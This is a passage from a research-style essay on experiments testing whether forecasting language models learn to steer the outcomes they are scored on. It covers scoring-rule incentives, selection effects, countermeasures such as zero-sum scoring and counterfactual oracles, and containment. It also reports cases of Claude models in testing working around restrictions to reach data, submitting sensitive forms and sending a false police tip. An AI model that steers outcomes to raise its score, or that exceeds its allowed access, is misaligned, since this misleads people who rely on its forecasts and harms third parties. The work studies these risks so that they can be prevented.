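This rises with $f$ at every level, so the answerer always scores better by making the named answer come true. Under the ordinary Brier score, it would score better by making a 30% event even less likely. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best-scoring probability to report for a named answer with a 30% chance is 40%. Reporting it scores 0.008 more than honesty, which is sixteen times the gain under the Brier score.

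Some newer systems don't use outcomes in training at all. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that outcomes arrive slowly and often reward lucky guesses. In their method, another language model grades each stretch of the forecaster's research on its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. Fabricated facts and other serious violations earn −1. Their 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions from around the start of September 2026, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the market. Influence over events, however large, would not change the forecaster's reward under this method. The forecaster could still gain by impressing the grader, which is a separate problem.

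Other developers use market prices as the reward. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, prices give more frequent feedback than outcomes but include the traders' errors. A forecast cannot change old prices or old outcomes, but if traders read a forecast while the market is live, it could move the price it will be scored against long before the event. According to the survey, existing evaluations have not yet established effects of this kind.

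A model that was never rewarded for influence might still use it after release. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson lists several ways this could happen without direct training for it. A model might learn to search for the answer with the highest expected score, and keep doing so when its answers begin to affect events. It might also generalise from historical data in ways its developers did not expect. Or a selection process other than ordinary training updates, such as competition between companies, might favour models that shape outcomes.

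### Live questions

*FutureWorld*, the live-question environment, runs on a daily cycle. At 8:00 each evening, the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and answers each question four times, and the system stores the answers. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, drops the questions that have no published outcome (over a third), computes rewards for the rest and updates the model. After eight days, three small models forecast better than they had at the start.

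The models' answers came before the events but had almost no way of affecting them. One sample question is about the temperature in Dallas, which a stored forecast does not change. If traders or depositors read such forecasts, the answers could influence the outcomes. Whether training would then reward the model for using that influence depends on how the update treats the outcomes.

### Where influence enters the update

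The slope of the average Brier score shows how the score responds to a small change in the announcement $p$. With $f(p)$ again standing for the event's actual chance, the slope is

$$2\,(p-f(p)) + \lambda\,(1-2p).$$

The term $2(p-f(p))$ comes from the error and pulls the answer towards the event's actual chance. The term $\lambda(1-2p)$ comes from the influence and pulls the answer away from 50%, because a more extreme answer makes the event more predictable. For an event with a 30% chance at $\lambda = 0.3$, the best-scoring answer is 15%, where the two pulls balance. Without the influence term, the answer would settle at 30%.

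Supervised learning leaves out the influence term because it treats the outcome as a fixed label. The update depends only on how a slightly different answer would have scored against the outcome that occurred. Training settles on a self-consistent answer, where $p = f(p)$. Leverage slows this down because the event's probability moves with the answer, which makes the average pull towards $b$ proportional to $1-\lambda$. At full leverage the pull disappears and the answer drifts at random. When influence is not linear and there are several self-consistent answers, as in a bank run, the starting point determines which one the model reaches. The model moves away from any self-consistent answer at which the event's probability changes faster than the answer does.

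Reinforcement learning can bring the influence term back. Suppose the model answers a question four times, and the environment draws a separate outcome for each answer, with the probability set by that answer. Answers that make their own outcomes more predictable then earn more reward on average, so the update favours them. This happens even if the algorithm is given no information about how the influence works.

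The result changes if all four answers are scored on one shared outcome, as in *FutureWorld*. Suppose the answers are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the same event at $\lambda = 0.3$, and readers respond to the average of the four. The event's chance is then 28.5% for all four answers. The table gives each answer's expected reward relative to the group average, which drives the update.

| Answer | Separate outcome for each answer | One shared outcome |
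|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.0080 | −0.0205 |
| 20% | +0.0080 | +0.0065 |
| 30% | 0.0000 | +0.0135 |
| 40% | −0.0160 | +0.0005 |

When each answer has its own outcome, training favours the low answers, and the model would end up at 15%. When the answers share one outcome, training favours the answer nearest to the event's actual chance. The low answers still make the event less likely, but every answer in the group benefits equally, so subtracting the group average removes the benefit. The influence term cancels exactly if the model's answers are spread symmetrically around their mean, and a lopsided spread leaves a small remainder. The same holds if readers see one of the four answers at random.

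Whether the influence term cancels depends on what the algorithm subtracts from each reward. Turtel and colleagues got their best results with ReMax, which in their version subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group average. That baseline does not include the shift in this particular outcome. With four answers to one shared outcome, a quarter of the influence term would remain, because each answer contributes a quarter of the average that readers respond to. The model would settle at about 27.6%. With a single answer per question, the whole influence term would remain.

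These results follow from the scoring formula, and nobody appears to have tested them on a language model. They matter for experimental design. If one laboratory's environment drew four outcomes per question and another's drew one, the first would train an outcome-shaper and the second an honest forecaster, even with the same model, questions and leverage.

### Selection between models

Removing the influence term from every update is not always enough. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration with very small learners. It introduced two "unit tests" in which a learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing future data.

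In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the learner's squared error on average, but reduces its error at the next step. The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to optimize only the immediate reward, so it should always defect.

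Learners given ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. The individual updates were still short-sighted, but the learners often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals. A learner that happened to have made its own future easier scored better at the comparison, so it was more likely to be copied.

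Looking further ahead explains only part of this, since population-based training caused failures even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and is now getting the benefit. To check this, they tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without a population. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only with a contrived starting memory. Without it, the learner learned to defect in every run.

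The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes the future easier leaves the benefit to another learner. It reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not clearly help in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased a user's interest in that kind of article and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Swapping had no clear effect on these changes in interest. The researchers attribute this to the copies of the environment becoming different from one another, so that a recommender that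 suits one audience does badly with the next.

Population-based training increased the drift only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it below that level. This looks like a threshold in ability, and the paper suggests that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The evidence is weak, because an audience with narrower interests is also easier to predict. Drift can therefore raise a recommender's accuracy, so sorting the results by accuracy doesn't isolate the skill that might cause drift.

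Developers often select between models, for instance by saving several versions during training and keeping the one with the best score. In an experiment on influence, such selection would reward shaping the outcomes even if no training update did. An experimenter can avoid this by deciding in advance at which training step to evaluate every copy.

### Passing the gradient through the decision

At the other extreme, Hudson's toy experiments build the influence term directly into the update. A forecaster predicts how likely each of eight outcomes would be under each of eight possible actions. A simulated decision-maker reads the forecasts and usually picks an action that looks good by its own preferences. A randomly generated neural network determines the true probabilities, which depend on the action and eight background variables. The training calculation includes the decision-maker's choice,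 so every update accounts for exactly how a small change in the forecasts would alter which action gets taken.

Without any countermeasure, the forecaster learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, which made it the most accurate of all the models on the actions taken. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at about the same point that the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson attributes the drop to a feedback loop. The worse the forecast for an action, the more the forecaster gains by keeping the decision-maker away from it, and the less it gains by correcting the forecast. Such a loop could produce a sudden change during training even if the leverage stays the same.

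Hudson's countermeasure is zero-sum scoring, in which a forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus that of a rival forecasting the same event. Making the event more predictable helps both equally, so it gains nothing. One version used an identical copy of the model as the rival. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both kept improving on all the measures. (Comparing several answers with their group average on a shared outcome is the same scoring rule, apart from a constant factor. In effect, *FutureWorld* already has its model compete against itself.)

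Hudson also tried to remove steering from forecasters that had already learned it. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as cutting the decision-maker out of the calculation, because the two methods produce almost the same updates. The dropout version removed more of the steering, and faster. Hudson guesses that dropout led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

In this small world, forecasters readily learned to shape outcomes, and training could undo much of that. The experiments compared training methods and did not vary the strength of the influence, so they provide little evidence about the shape of a dose-response curve. The forecasters also had an advantage over a language model in reinforcement learning, because the calculation gave them the exact effect of each change, while a language model has to learn it from noisy outcomes.

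### How noise can delay the onset

That noise matters most at low leverage. For the event with a 30% chance, the gain from influence takes roughly 134,000 scored answers to equal one standard error at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only about 400 at $\lambda = 0.3$.

A deliberately crude model shows how this can change the curve. In the model, a learner gives either the honest answer or the best-scoring one. At the start, it gives the best-scoring one 1% of the time. Each scored answer changes the log-odds of giving the best-scoring answer by 0.01 times the difference in score, and training lasts for 100,000 answers. The table shows shifts in percentage points from the honest answer of 30%.

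| Leverage λ | Answers needed for the gain to equal one standard error | Shift of a perfect maximiser | Average shift of the crude learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 134,000 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 4,700 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 15 | 14.8 |

As $\lambda$ rises, the perfect maximiser's answers move steadily away from honesty, while the crude learner's answers barely change at first and then shift almost completely. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the whole of training pushes the log-odds of the habit up by 0.5, less than the random variation of about 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.3$, it pushes them up by 9, and the habit takes over completely. The learner follows the same rule at every $\lambda$, so this late, sudden shift involves no change in its aims.

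Longer training would help distinguish this from the threshold view. Training the crude learner for twice as long raises its use of the best-scoring answer at $\lambda = 0.2$ from 13% to 68%, so the onset moves to a lower dose. An experimenter who controls the environment can also calculate each answer's average score and use that as the reward, which removes the sampling noise. If the onset then occurs at a lower dose, noise was delaying it.

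Real models could differ from the crude learner in either direction. They train on many questions at once and can learn much faster from some of them. For an event with a 5% chance at $\lambda = 0.1$, the gain equals one standard error after about 6,100 answers, and a model might apply what it learns there to harder cases. The open-ended reward also gives a clearer signal, and would take about 8,400 answers to reach that point for the 30% event. But a model that tends to answer in round numbers could show a jump even without noise. If it only answers in multiples of ten, moving from 30% to 20% doesn't increase its reward until leverage exceeds one sixth.

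### Keeping the leverage and removing the reward

Several proposals for safer answerers would make useful comparison groups, with runs in which the answerer has the same influence over outcomes but is not rewarded for using it. If the answerer still shaped outcomes in those runs, the reward for influence could not fully explain the behavior.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment with fictional companies uses their *counterfactual oracle* design. For each question, a random device determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people read it, and the oracle gets no reward that depends on it. Occasionally nobody does, and an automatic system scores the answer once the event has happened. Only unread answers affect the oracle's reward, and those can't influence the outcome, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

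That is not always what readers want to know. For the company whose profit rose from 6 to 7.8 after a forecast of 6, only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published. The problem doesn't arise under the linear mixture used here for yes-or-no questions, because the undisturbed chance $b$ is also self-consistent.

The design also wastes most of the data. If the device hides 5% of the answers, 100,000 questions yield only 5,000 scored ones. A comparison arm should therefore get as many scored answers as the main runs, or its honesty might only reflect less training. The design might also still reward influence. A public answer on Monday may change what happens on Tuesday and make a hidden question that day easier. No single score would reward the Monday answer for this, but selection between models could, much as it did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

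Zero-sum scoring is easier to add to an existing setup. The experimenter keeps the environment at, say, $\lambda = 0.3$, gets a second answer to each question from the same model, and subtracts its score on the same outcome from the first answer's score. For the 30% event, the model should then settle at 30% rather than 15%. Hudson's proofs assume that the competing forecasters have the same information, which is nearly true of two answers from one model.

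Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more thorough change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. Training would push the answers towards the probabilities that the data support, and would not reward them for what happens afterwards. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no trained system that an experiment could use as one of its arms.

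A rough stand-in would be a model that learns from a fixed set of past cases, with outcomes as labels, and then answers questions in an environment where its answers can influence the outcomes. If the past cases include events that earlier forecasts influenced, an accurate model will learn how people react to forecasts. It would need that knowledge to give self-consistent answers, but it could also use it to steer outcomes.

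## Building an environment with adjustable influence

Training can reward an answerer for influencing outcomes only if its answers affect them, so the experimenter needs an environment in which the answer changes the outcome by a known amount. The designs in this section are proposals, but researchers have already tried some of their parts, such as a test that measures influence and a way to add influence to ordinary data.

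### Four routes from answer to outcome

| Route | What the experimenter raises | How exactly they can set it | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Probability that the outcome follows the answer | Exactly | Low |
| Simulated reader | How much the reader's action depends on the forecast | Exactly for a simple program, by trial and measurement for a language model | Moderate |
| Simulated market or population | Share of people who see the forecast | Poorly, because people's reactions combine | High |
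| Decision-maker | Probability of choosing the policy that the forecasts favour | Exactly, but the forecast acts in steps | High where people use forecasts as advice |

The simplest method is for the software to toss a weighted coin for each answer. With probability $\lambda$, the software draws the outcome using the announced probability $p$. Otherwise it uses $b$, the event's probability without the answer's influence. The event's overall probability is then exactly $(1-\lambda)b + \lambda p$, and the experimenter can choose any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Each scored answer needs its own toss and its own outcome, since a shared outcome can cancel the reward for influence.

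The coin also works on questions that have already resolved. Nobody knows the true $b$ of a past event, but the software can keep the recorded outcome with probability $1-\lambda$ and otherwise draw a new one from the answer. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) did much the same to six public datasets, including ones on breast cancer and loan approval. When a prediction contradicted the recorded outcome, they kept that outcome with a fixed probability and otherwise changed it to match the prediction. Keeping it 80% of the time corresponds to a leverage of 0.2.

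When questions are about past events, the experimenter doesn't know $b$ and so can't calculate the ideal answer, and a language model may remember what really happened. Invented questions avoid both problems. For example, the answerer could read about a fictional bank's reserves and bad loans, while the experimenter uses their own formula to calculate the bank's chance of failure from those figures.

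Tossing a coin resembles a market with several equally popular forecasters. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, describe a "mixture economy" in which each customer picks one of $C$ firms at random, so a change in one firm's predictions affects a given customer with probability $1/C$. If customers did whatever their chosen forecaster predicted, each of five forecasters would have a leverage of 0.2. Firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Five firms that used copies of one language model might gain that power without any agreement, because the copies would tend to give the same answer.

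In the second route, a simulated reader acts on the forecast, such as a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money. If the depositor is a short program, the experimenter can specify exactly how its decision depends on the forecast. A language model playing the depositor is more lifelike, but telling it to give the forecast a weight of 30% may not produce a leverage of 0.3.

The two routes can be combined. Suppose the language-model reader is found to move the event's chance by 0.6 percentage points for every point the forecast moves. The software could show the reader the real forecast with probability 0.5 and the honest forecast $b$ otherwise, which gives a leverage of 0.3. Experimenters can then adjust the leverage by changing that probability, without changing the reader.

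The reader should receive only the number. If it also read the answerer's reasoning, the answerer could increase its influence by learning to write more persuasively, so that influence would not stay fixed during training.

A simulated population is harder to control. Imagine a bank with 100 depositors that fails if at least 50 of them withdraw. Depositors who haven't seen the forecast withdraw with a 30% chance. Those who have seen it withdraw with whatever probability it announced. The experimenter raises the share of depositors who see it:

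| Share who see the forecast | Chance of failure after a forecast of 0% | Chance of failure after a forecast of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | under 1% |
| 20% | almost 0 | 13% |
| 30% | almost 0 | 62% |
| 40% | almost 0 | 96% |

Equal increases in the share of readers give the AI almost no leverage at first and then a great deal. An experimenter who plotted outcome-shaping against that share would see it start suddenly, but the bank would have caused the jump. The horizontal axis should therefore show the leverage the AI actually has.

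Rival forecasters further complicate a simulated market. In a simple model with two firms offering perfect substitutes, Hardt and colleagues prove that competition can leave both with no power over their customers. An experimenter who added a second forecaster for realism could therefore greatly reduce the AI's influence without changing the influence setting.

The last way a forecast can affect the outcome is by changing someone's decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will probably return to hospital can prompt a follow-up that prevents the return. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In a simulation, the experimenter can set how often the doctor follows the forecast, but the forecast affects the outcome only when it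 changes what the doctor does. If the doctor acts at a threshold of 50%, raising the forecast from 49% to 50% may have a large effect, while raising it from 60% to 70% may have none.

Decisions based on a forecast can also leave a question without any correct answer. Suppose a nurse visits every patient whose forecast is 50% or more, and a visit cuts the chance of readmission from 60% to 20%. A forecast of 60% is wrong because it triggers a visit that lowers the chance to 20%, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because the nurse doesn't visit and the chance stays at 60%. The experimenter then has no honest baseline to compare the AI's answers with. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the visit solves this, since "60% without, 20% with" is correct whatever the nurse does.

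The coin is the best choice for the main dose-response curve, because any bend in the curve then comes from the scoring rule, the training or the model. Repeating a few doses with a simulated reader would show whether the result holds in a more natural setting. Populations and decision-makers are better left until later, because they add their own jumps to the curve.

### Reach, response and awareness

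"More influence" can mean that an answerer's answers reach more people or events, that each reader responds more strongly, or that the answerer knows about its effect, so the environment needs a separate setting for each.

Reach and response together determine leverage. A leverage of 0.2 can come from a reader who sees every forecast and moves a fifth of the way towards it, or from one who sees one forecast in five and moves all the way to it. A yes-or-no event is equally likely in either case, so an experimenter can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

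That changes if the answerer can tell which forecasts people will read. If the prompt marked a fifth of the questions "for publication", the leverage would be 1 on those and 0 on the rest. A perfect score-maximiser would answer 0% or 100% to the marked questions and answer the others honestly. If the leverage were instead 0.2 on every question, which gives the same average, the maximiser would answer 23% for an event with a 30% chance.

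An answer can also affect the outcomes of other questions, as when a forecast about one bank frightens another bank's depositors. The reward for one answer would then depend on the answers to other questions, and the simple formula for the best answer would no longer apply. The main experiment should therefore let each answer affect only its own outcome. It should also give all readers the same number, because tailoring the number to each reader would give the AI more power over the outcome. Hardt and colleagues show that, in their model, a monopoly has the most power when it can fully personalise its decisions.

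The answerer's awareness of its influence depends on what it is shown. It can learn to shape outcomes without being told about its influence, since training updates can still favour the answers that score well. Telling it might change its answers even before any training in the environment, because a language model's pretraining text includes many discussions of self-fulfilling prophecies. It might exaggerate or become more careful.

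In the main experiment, the experimenter should vary only how strongly the answer affects the outcome it is scored on. The reach and the prompt should be the same for every copy, including the control. The prompt can say that outcomes may or may not depend on forecasts, which is true at every dose. It should not state the actual leverage at this stage, because copies at different doses would then read different text.

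A smaller experiment could test awareness separately, with four groups: leverage of 0 or 0.3, each with and without a statement that the forecast affects the outcome. The copies that read the statement but have no influence would show what the suggestion does by itself. (Their prompt would be false, so the experimenter shouldn't reuse those copies for anything else.)

### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues introduced *performative power* to measure how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. They compare what people do now with what they would do if the company took some other action:

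$$P = \sup_{a}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),\,z_a(u)\big)\big].$$

Here $z(u)$ describes person $u$ as they are now, $z_a(u)$ describes the same person after action $a$, and "dist" is any measure of distance that suits the problem. The formula averages the change over all $n$ people, and "sup" means taking the largest such average over the available actions.

To apply this to an answerer, let each $u$ be a question, let $z(u)$ be the event's chance after an honest answer, and let the actions be the other probabilities the answerer could announce. Announcing $p$ instead of the honest answer $b$ moves the chance by $\lambda|p-b|$. For a 30% event, announcing 100% causes the largest change, so the performative power is $0.7\lambda$. For a 50% event, it is $0.5\lambda$.

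Leverage is the more convenient dose because one value describes every question. Performative power is more useful when influence isn't linear and no single λ exists, as with the bank's 100 depositors. The experimenter can still find how far the answerer could move the event's probability. Trying any one alternative answer gives a lower bound, because the most effective answer would move the probability at least as far.

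Hardt and colleagues also use the definition to prove a limit on the reward for steering. Accounting for one's influence can improve the average loss by at most $4LP$ compared with ordinary learning from past data, where $L$ is how sharply the loss can change with the data. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, $L$ is 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a 30% event gives $P = 0.07$ and a limit of 0.28. The actual gain is 0.0005, and even a perfect score would improve on honesty by only 0.21. The theorem guarantees that an answerer with no power gains nothing from steering, but its limit is too loose to estimate the gain for this question.

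*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power on real people by giving more than 80 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The study covered about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. These figures are relative to the result's usual number of clicks, so they don't translate directly into a leverage of 0.42. But they show that a small change in what a system displays can strongly affect what people do, so an experiment on answerers should test more than tiny doses of influence.

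### Comparison arms

The basic control, the copy trained at λ = 0, shows how far answers drift because of the training method alone.

A *sham arm* is useful when the environment includes visible readers. In this arm, depositors read the forecast and react to it, and the answerer sees the same reactions as it would in the other arms. But its score depends on a twin bank whose depositors never saw the forecast. If the answers of the copy in the sham arm become as extreme as those of a copy with real influence, the reward for influence can't be the explanation, and the model may instead be picking up a habit from watching people react.

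The experimenter must also keep the questions comparable across doses. The mixture formula does part of this automatically, because the honest answer is $b$ at every leverage below 1, but other formulas don't. For example, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, model the outcome as a fixed base plus α times the prediction. With a base of 30% and α = 0.3, the self-consistent answer is about 43%, so a copy that moved from 30% to 43% would just be forecasting correctly. Lowering the base to 21% brings the self-consistent answer back to 30% and makes the formula identical to the mixture.

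Higher leverage can still make events easier to predict once the answerer starts using it. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the best-scoring answer of 15% lowers the chance of a 30% event to 25.5%. Some of the answers' movement away from 30% might therefore be ordinary learning about an event that has become less likely.

A *yoked arm* can separate the effect of influence from that of accurate forecasting. Psychologists use yoked controls to give two subjects the same experiences while only one can control them. Here, the experimenter trains a second copy of the AI on the questions and outcomes from the first copy's run, so the second copy's answers don't affect the outcomes. If both copies learn perfectly, the first copy's answers end at 15% and the yoked copy's at 25.5%. The yoked copy's result shows how far the answers would move through accurate forecasting alone.

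Influence also reduces the penalty for mistakes, and none of these arms fixes that. If an answerer misjudges an even question by 20 percentage points, the error adds 0.04 to its average Brier score at λ = 0, but only 0.008 at λ = 0.4, because the outcome moves partway towards the mistaken answer. Training therefore corrects errors more weakly at high doses, and the answers may become more scattered without any outcome-shaping. Even questions help to reveal this because a perfect maximiser still answers 50% to them until leverage reaches one half, so extra scatter on them at lower doses suggests poor correction.

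### Checking the delivered leverage

The experimenter should measure the leverage before and after training, because a setting of 0.3 in the software doesn't guarantee a leverage of 0.3. A bug might pass an old forecast to the reader, or a language-model reader might ignore the number.

Comparing ordinary forecasts with outcomes can't show whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes. Banks with high forecasts fail more often than banks with low ones even if nobody reads the forecasts, because a good forecaster gives high numbers to weak banks. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that if a forecaster always gives the same answer to the same evidence, then in general no amount of data from it can separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the evidence.

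Gower-Winter and Krempl's solution is to assign answers at random, as a medical trial assigns treatments. For each case, the software announces 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the evidence. The experimenter then compares how often the event happened in the two groups. Under the mixture formula, the probability of the event is $(1-\lambda)b$ after a forced 0 and $(1-\lambda)b+\lambda$ after a forced 1. The difference is exactly $\lambda$, so the test also estimates the strength of the influence.

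To decide whether a difference is more than luck, Gower-Winter and Krempl use a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the answer had no effect. Their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group simplifies to

$$N = 3.841\times\frac{2m(1-m)}{\lambda^2},$$

where $m$ is the average of the event's chances after a forced 0 and a forced 1, λ is the difference between those chances, and 3.841 is the test's cut-off at the usual 5% significance level. If the undisturbed chance is 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the two chances are 0.27 and 0.37, so $m = 0.32$ and the formula gives about 170 cases per group. At λ = 0.02 it gives about 4,100.

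These numbers are too small for a reliable check. The derivation puts the average counts into the test and asks when the result would just reach the cut-off. Real counts vary around the average, so about half of all experiments of that size would miss the influence. In statistical terms, the power is about 50%. Standard power calculations give larger samples:

| Leverage λ | Cases per group, 50% power | 80% power | 90% power |
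|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170 | 340 | 460 |
| 0.02 | 4,100 | 8,300 | 11,100 |

Detecting that λ is above zero is also easier than measuring it precisely. With 170 cases per group and a true leverage of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0 to 0.2. Narrowing it to 0.01 either side of the estimate takes about 16,500 cases per group. A coin environment can produce that many almost instantly, but an environment with a language-model reader would take much longer.

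In a simulation, unlike in the real world, the experimenter can run each case twice with the same random numbers, once with the answer forced to 0 and once with it forced to 1. Only the answer differs between the runs, so a single changed outcome proves that the answer has influence. In the coin environment, the outcome changes in a share λ of the pairs. At λ = 0.02, 150 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one change. Measuring a leverage of 0.1 to within 0.01 takes about 3,500 pairs.

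Both versions can miss influence that works in opposite directions in different cases. If a forecast of failure ruined weak banks but prompted rescues of strong ones, the average difference between the groups could be zero. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that the effect is uniform across cases, and acknowledge that without this assumption their test can detect influence but can't rule it out. Repeating the comparison within sets of similar questions helps. In the paired version, the experimenter can also count the changes in each direction.

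Forcing answers of 0 and 1 also doesn't show how the outcome responds to answers in between. Readers might dismiss a forecast of 100% as absurd but act on one of 80%. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed a gentler method for systems already in use and tried it on part of a search engine. They added a little random noise to each prediction and checked whether the noise affected the system's later predictions. Adding noise to an answerer's predictions in the same way would measure how the outcome responds to small changes around its usual answers, and that response determines the answerer's incentive to exaggerate.

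With noise of about 5 percentage points on a 30% forecast, the gentler method needs roughly 32,000 cases to detect a leverage of 0.1 with 50% power, compared with about 340 in total for forced answers. In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid collecting most of this extra data by forcing several intermediate answers, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

Weak influence is hard to detect in real data too. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full data on men's clothing showed a tiny effect of position, but the test detected this effect in only 52% of repeated samples of 100,000 records.

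### Keeping the experiment away from real people

The experiment deliberately rewards a model for changing outcomes, so the outcomes should be simulated. If the questions concerned real banks or real patients, a successful experiment would produce a model that had learned to make its forecasts come true in ways that harmed them. Fictional names are safer even inside a simulation, because a leaked forecast about a fictional bank couldn't start a run on a real one.

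Closing off the environment also helps keep the leverage measurement accurate. An answerer with web access might find a second way to affect the outcome, such as contacting someone involved. The randomised-answer test would not detect this because it changes only the announced number, so the true leverage would be higher than the measured leverage.

Models have already acted on real websites when their developers were only testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of cases, including some where Claude models submitted sensitive forms they should not have and others where they worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example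 tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Nobody intended to reward Claude for influencing a police investigation. The incident shows how easily a routine test with live access can involve people outside it, but it is evidence about containment, not about forecasters shaping outcomes.

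An answerer that only has to produce probabilities needs very little access. The experimenter can run it without an internet connection and let one small program read its output, accept a number between 0 and 1, and discard everything else. The coin, the simulated readers and the scoring code can run on a separate system that the answerer can't modify. The trained copies should stay in the closed environment after the experiment, since some of them may have learned to exploit whatever influence they have. Researchers can study them there without anyone relying on their forecasts.

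## Measuring whether the answerer shapes outcomes

An answerer can improve its score by using its influence to shape outcomes. But greater influence can also improve its score if its answers stay the same, so better scores at higher influence are not enough to establish that it is shaping outcomes.

For an event with a 30% chance, an honest forecaster that errs by 15 percentage points might announce 15% half the time and 45% the other half. Its average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.2325 at λ = 0. At λ = 0.3, the event's probability moves part of the way toward each announced figure, and the same answers score 0.219. This 0.0135 improvement is larger than the 0.009 a perfect score-maximiser could gain by steering, even though the event still happens 30% of the time on average.

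A forecaster with a fixed habit of overconfidence also scores better when its answers influence the outcome. If it announces 20% for this event at every dose, its score improves from 0.22 with no influence to 0.202, because the announcement lowers the event's chance to 27%. It isn't choosing its answer for that effect, since it would say 20% with no influence at all. The experimenter therefore needs to compare each copy's answers with the control's.

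### What to measure

Here are several candidate measures for the 30% event at λ = 0.3, where 15% is the best-scoring answer:

| Answer | Event's chance afterwards | Gap between answer and chance | Shift in the event's chance | Variance of the outcome | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 34.5% | 10.5 points | +4.5 points | 0.226 | 0.237 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 22.5% | 27.75% | 5.25 points | −2.25 points | 0.200 | 0.203 |
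| 15% | 25.5% | 10.5 points | −4.5 points | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0% | 21% | 21 points | −9 points | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The gap measures how wrong the answer is once people have heard it. In a simulation, the experimenter can calculate it directly. Outside simulations, Boeken and colleagues' formula estimates its square from repeated resolutions. But the gap can't be used to distinguish steering from error, since the best-scoring answer of 15% and a mistaken answer of 45% both have a gap of 10.5 points.

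The shift in the event's chance is closest to what people outside the experiment would care about. Its upper limit, which Hardt and colleagues call performative power, is 21 points here, so the best-scoring answer uses about a fifth of it. The drawback is that the shift grows with the dose even when the answers stay the same. Announcing 20% moves this event's chance by one point at λ = 0.1 and by five at λ = 0.5.

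The outcome's variance falls under the best-scoring answer and rises under the 45% mistake, so it can be used to tell those two apart. But variance falls furthest when the answerer announces 0%, which scores no better than an honest answer. Measuring variance would also fail to detect an answerer that shaped outcomes for some reason other than making them predictable.

If readers see an explanation as well as a number, the answerer can also steer through its wording. To measure this, the experimenter can give some simulated readers the copy's own explanation and others an explanation that the control wrote for the same number. Any difference in the event's chance comes from the wording. The size of such effects probably won't carry over from one setting to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how manipulation by language models changed with the size of an incentive. For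 one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the slope was −0.346 in one task and +0.181 in another. In an inbox-sorting task, the incentive had no effect, as the researchers had predicted.

### Captured share

*Captured share* is the part of the score gain available from influence that the answerer actually obtains. If $B_\lambda$ is the average Brier score at leverage λ, $b$ the honest answer and $p^*$ the best-scoring one, then

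$$\text{captured share} = \frac{B_\lambda(\text{control's answers}) - B_\lambda(\text{copy's answers})}{B_\lambda(b) - B_\lambda(p^*)}.$$

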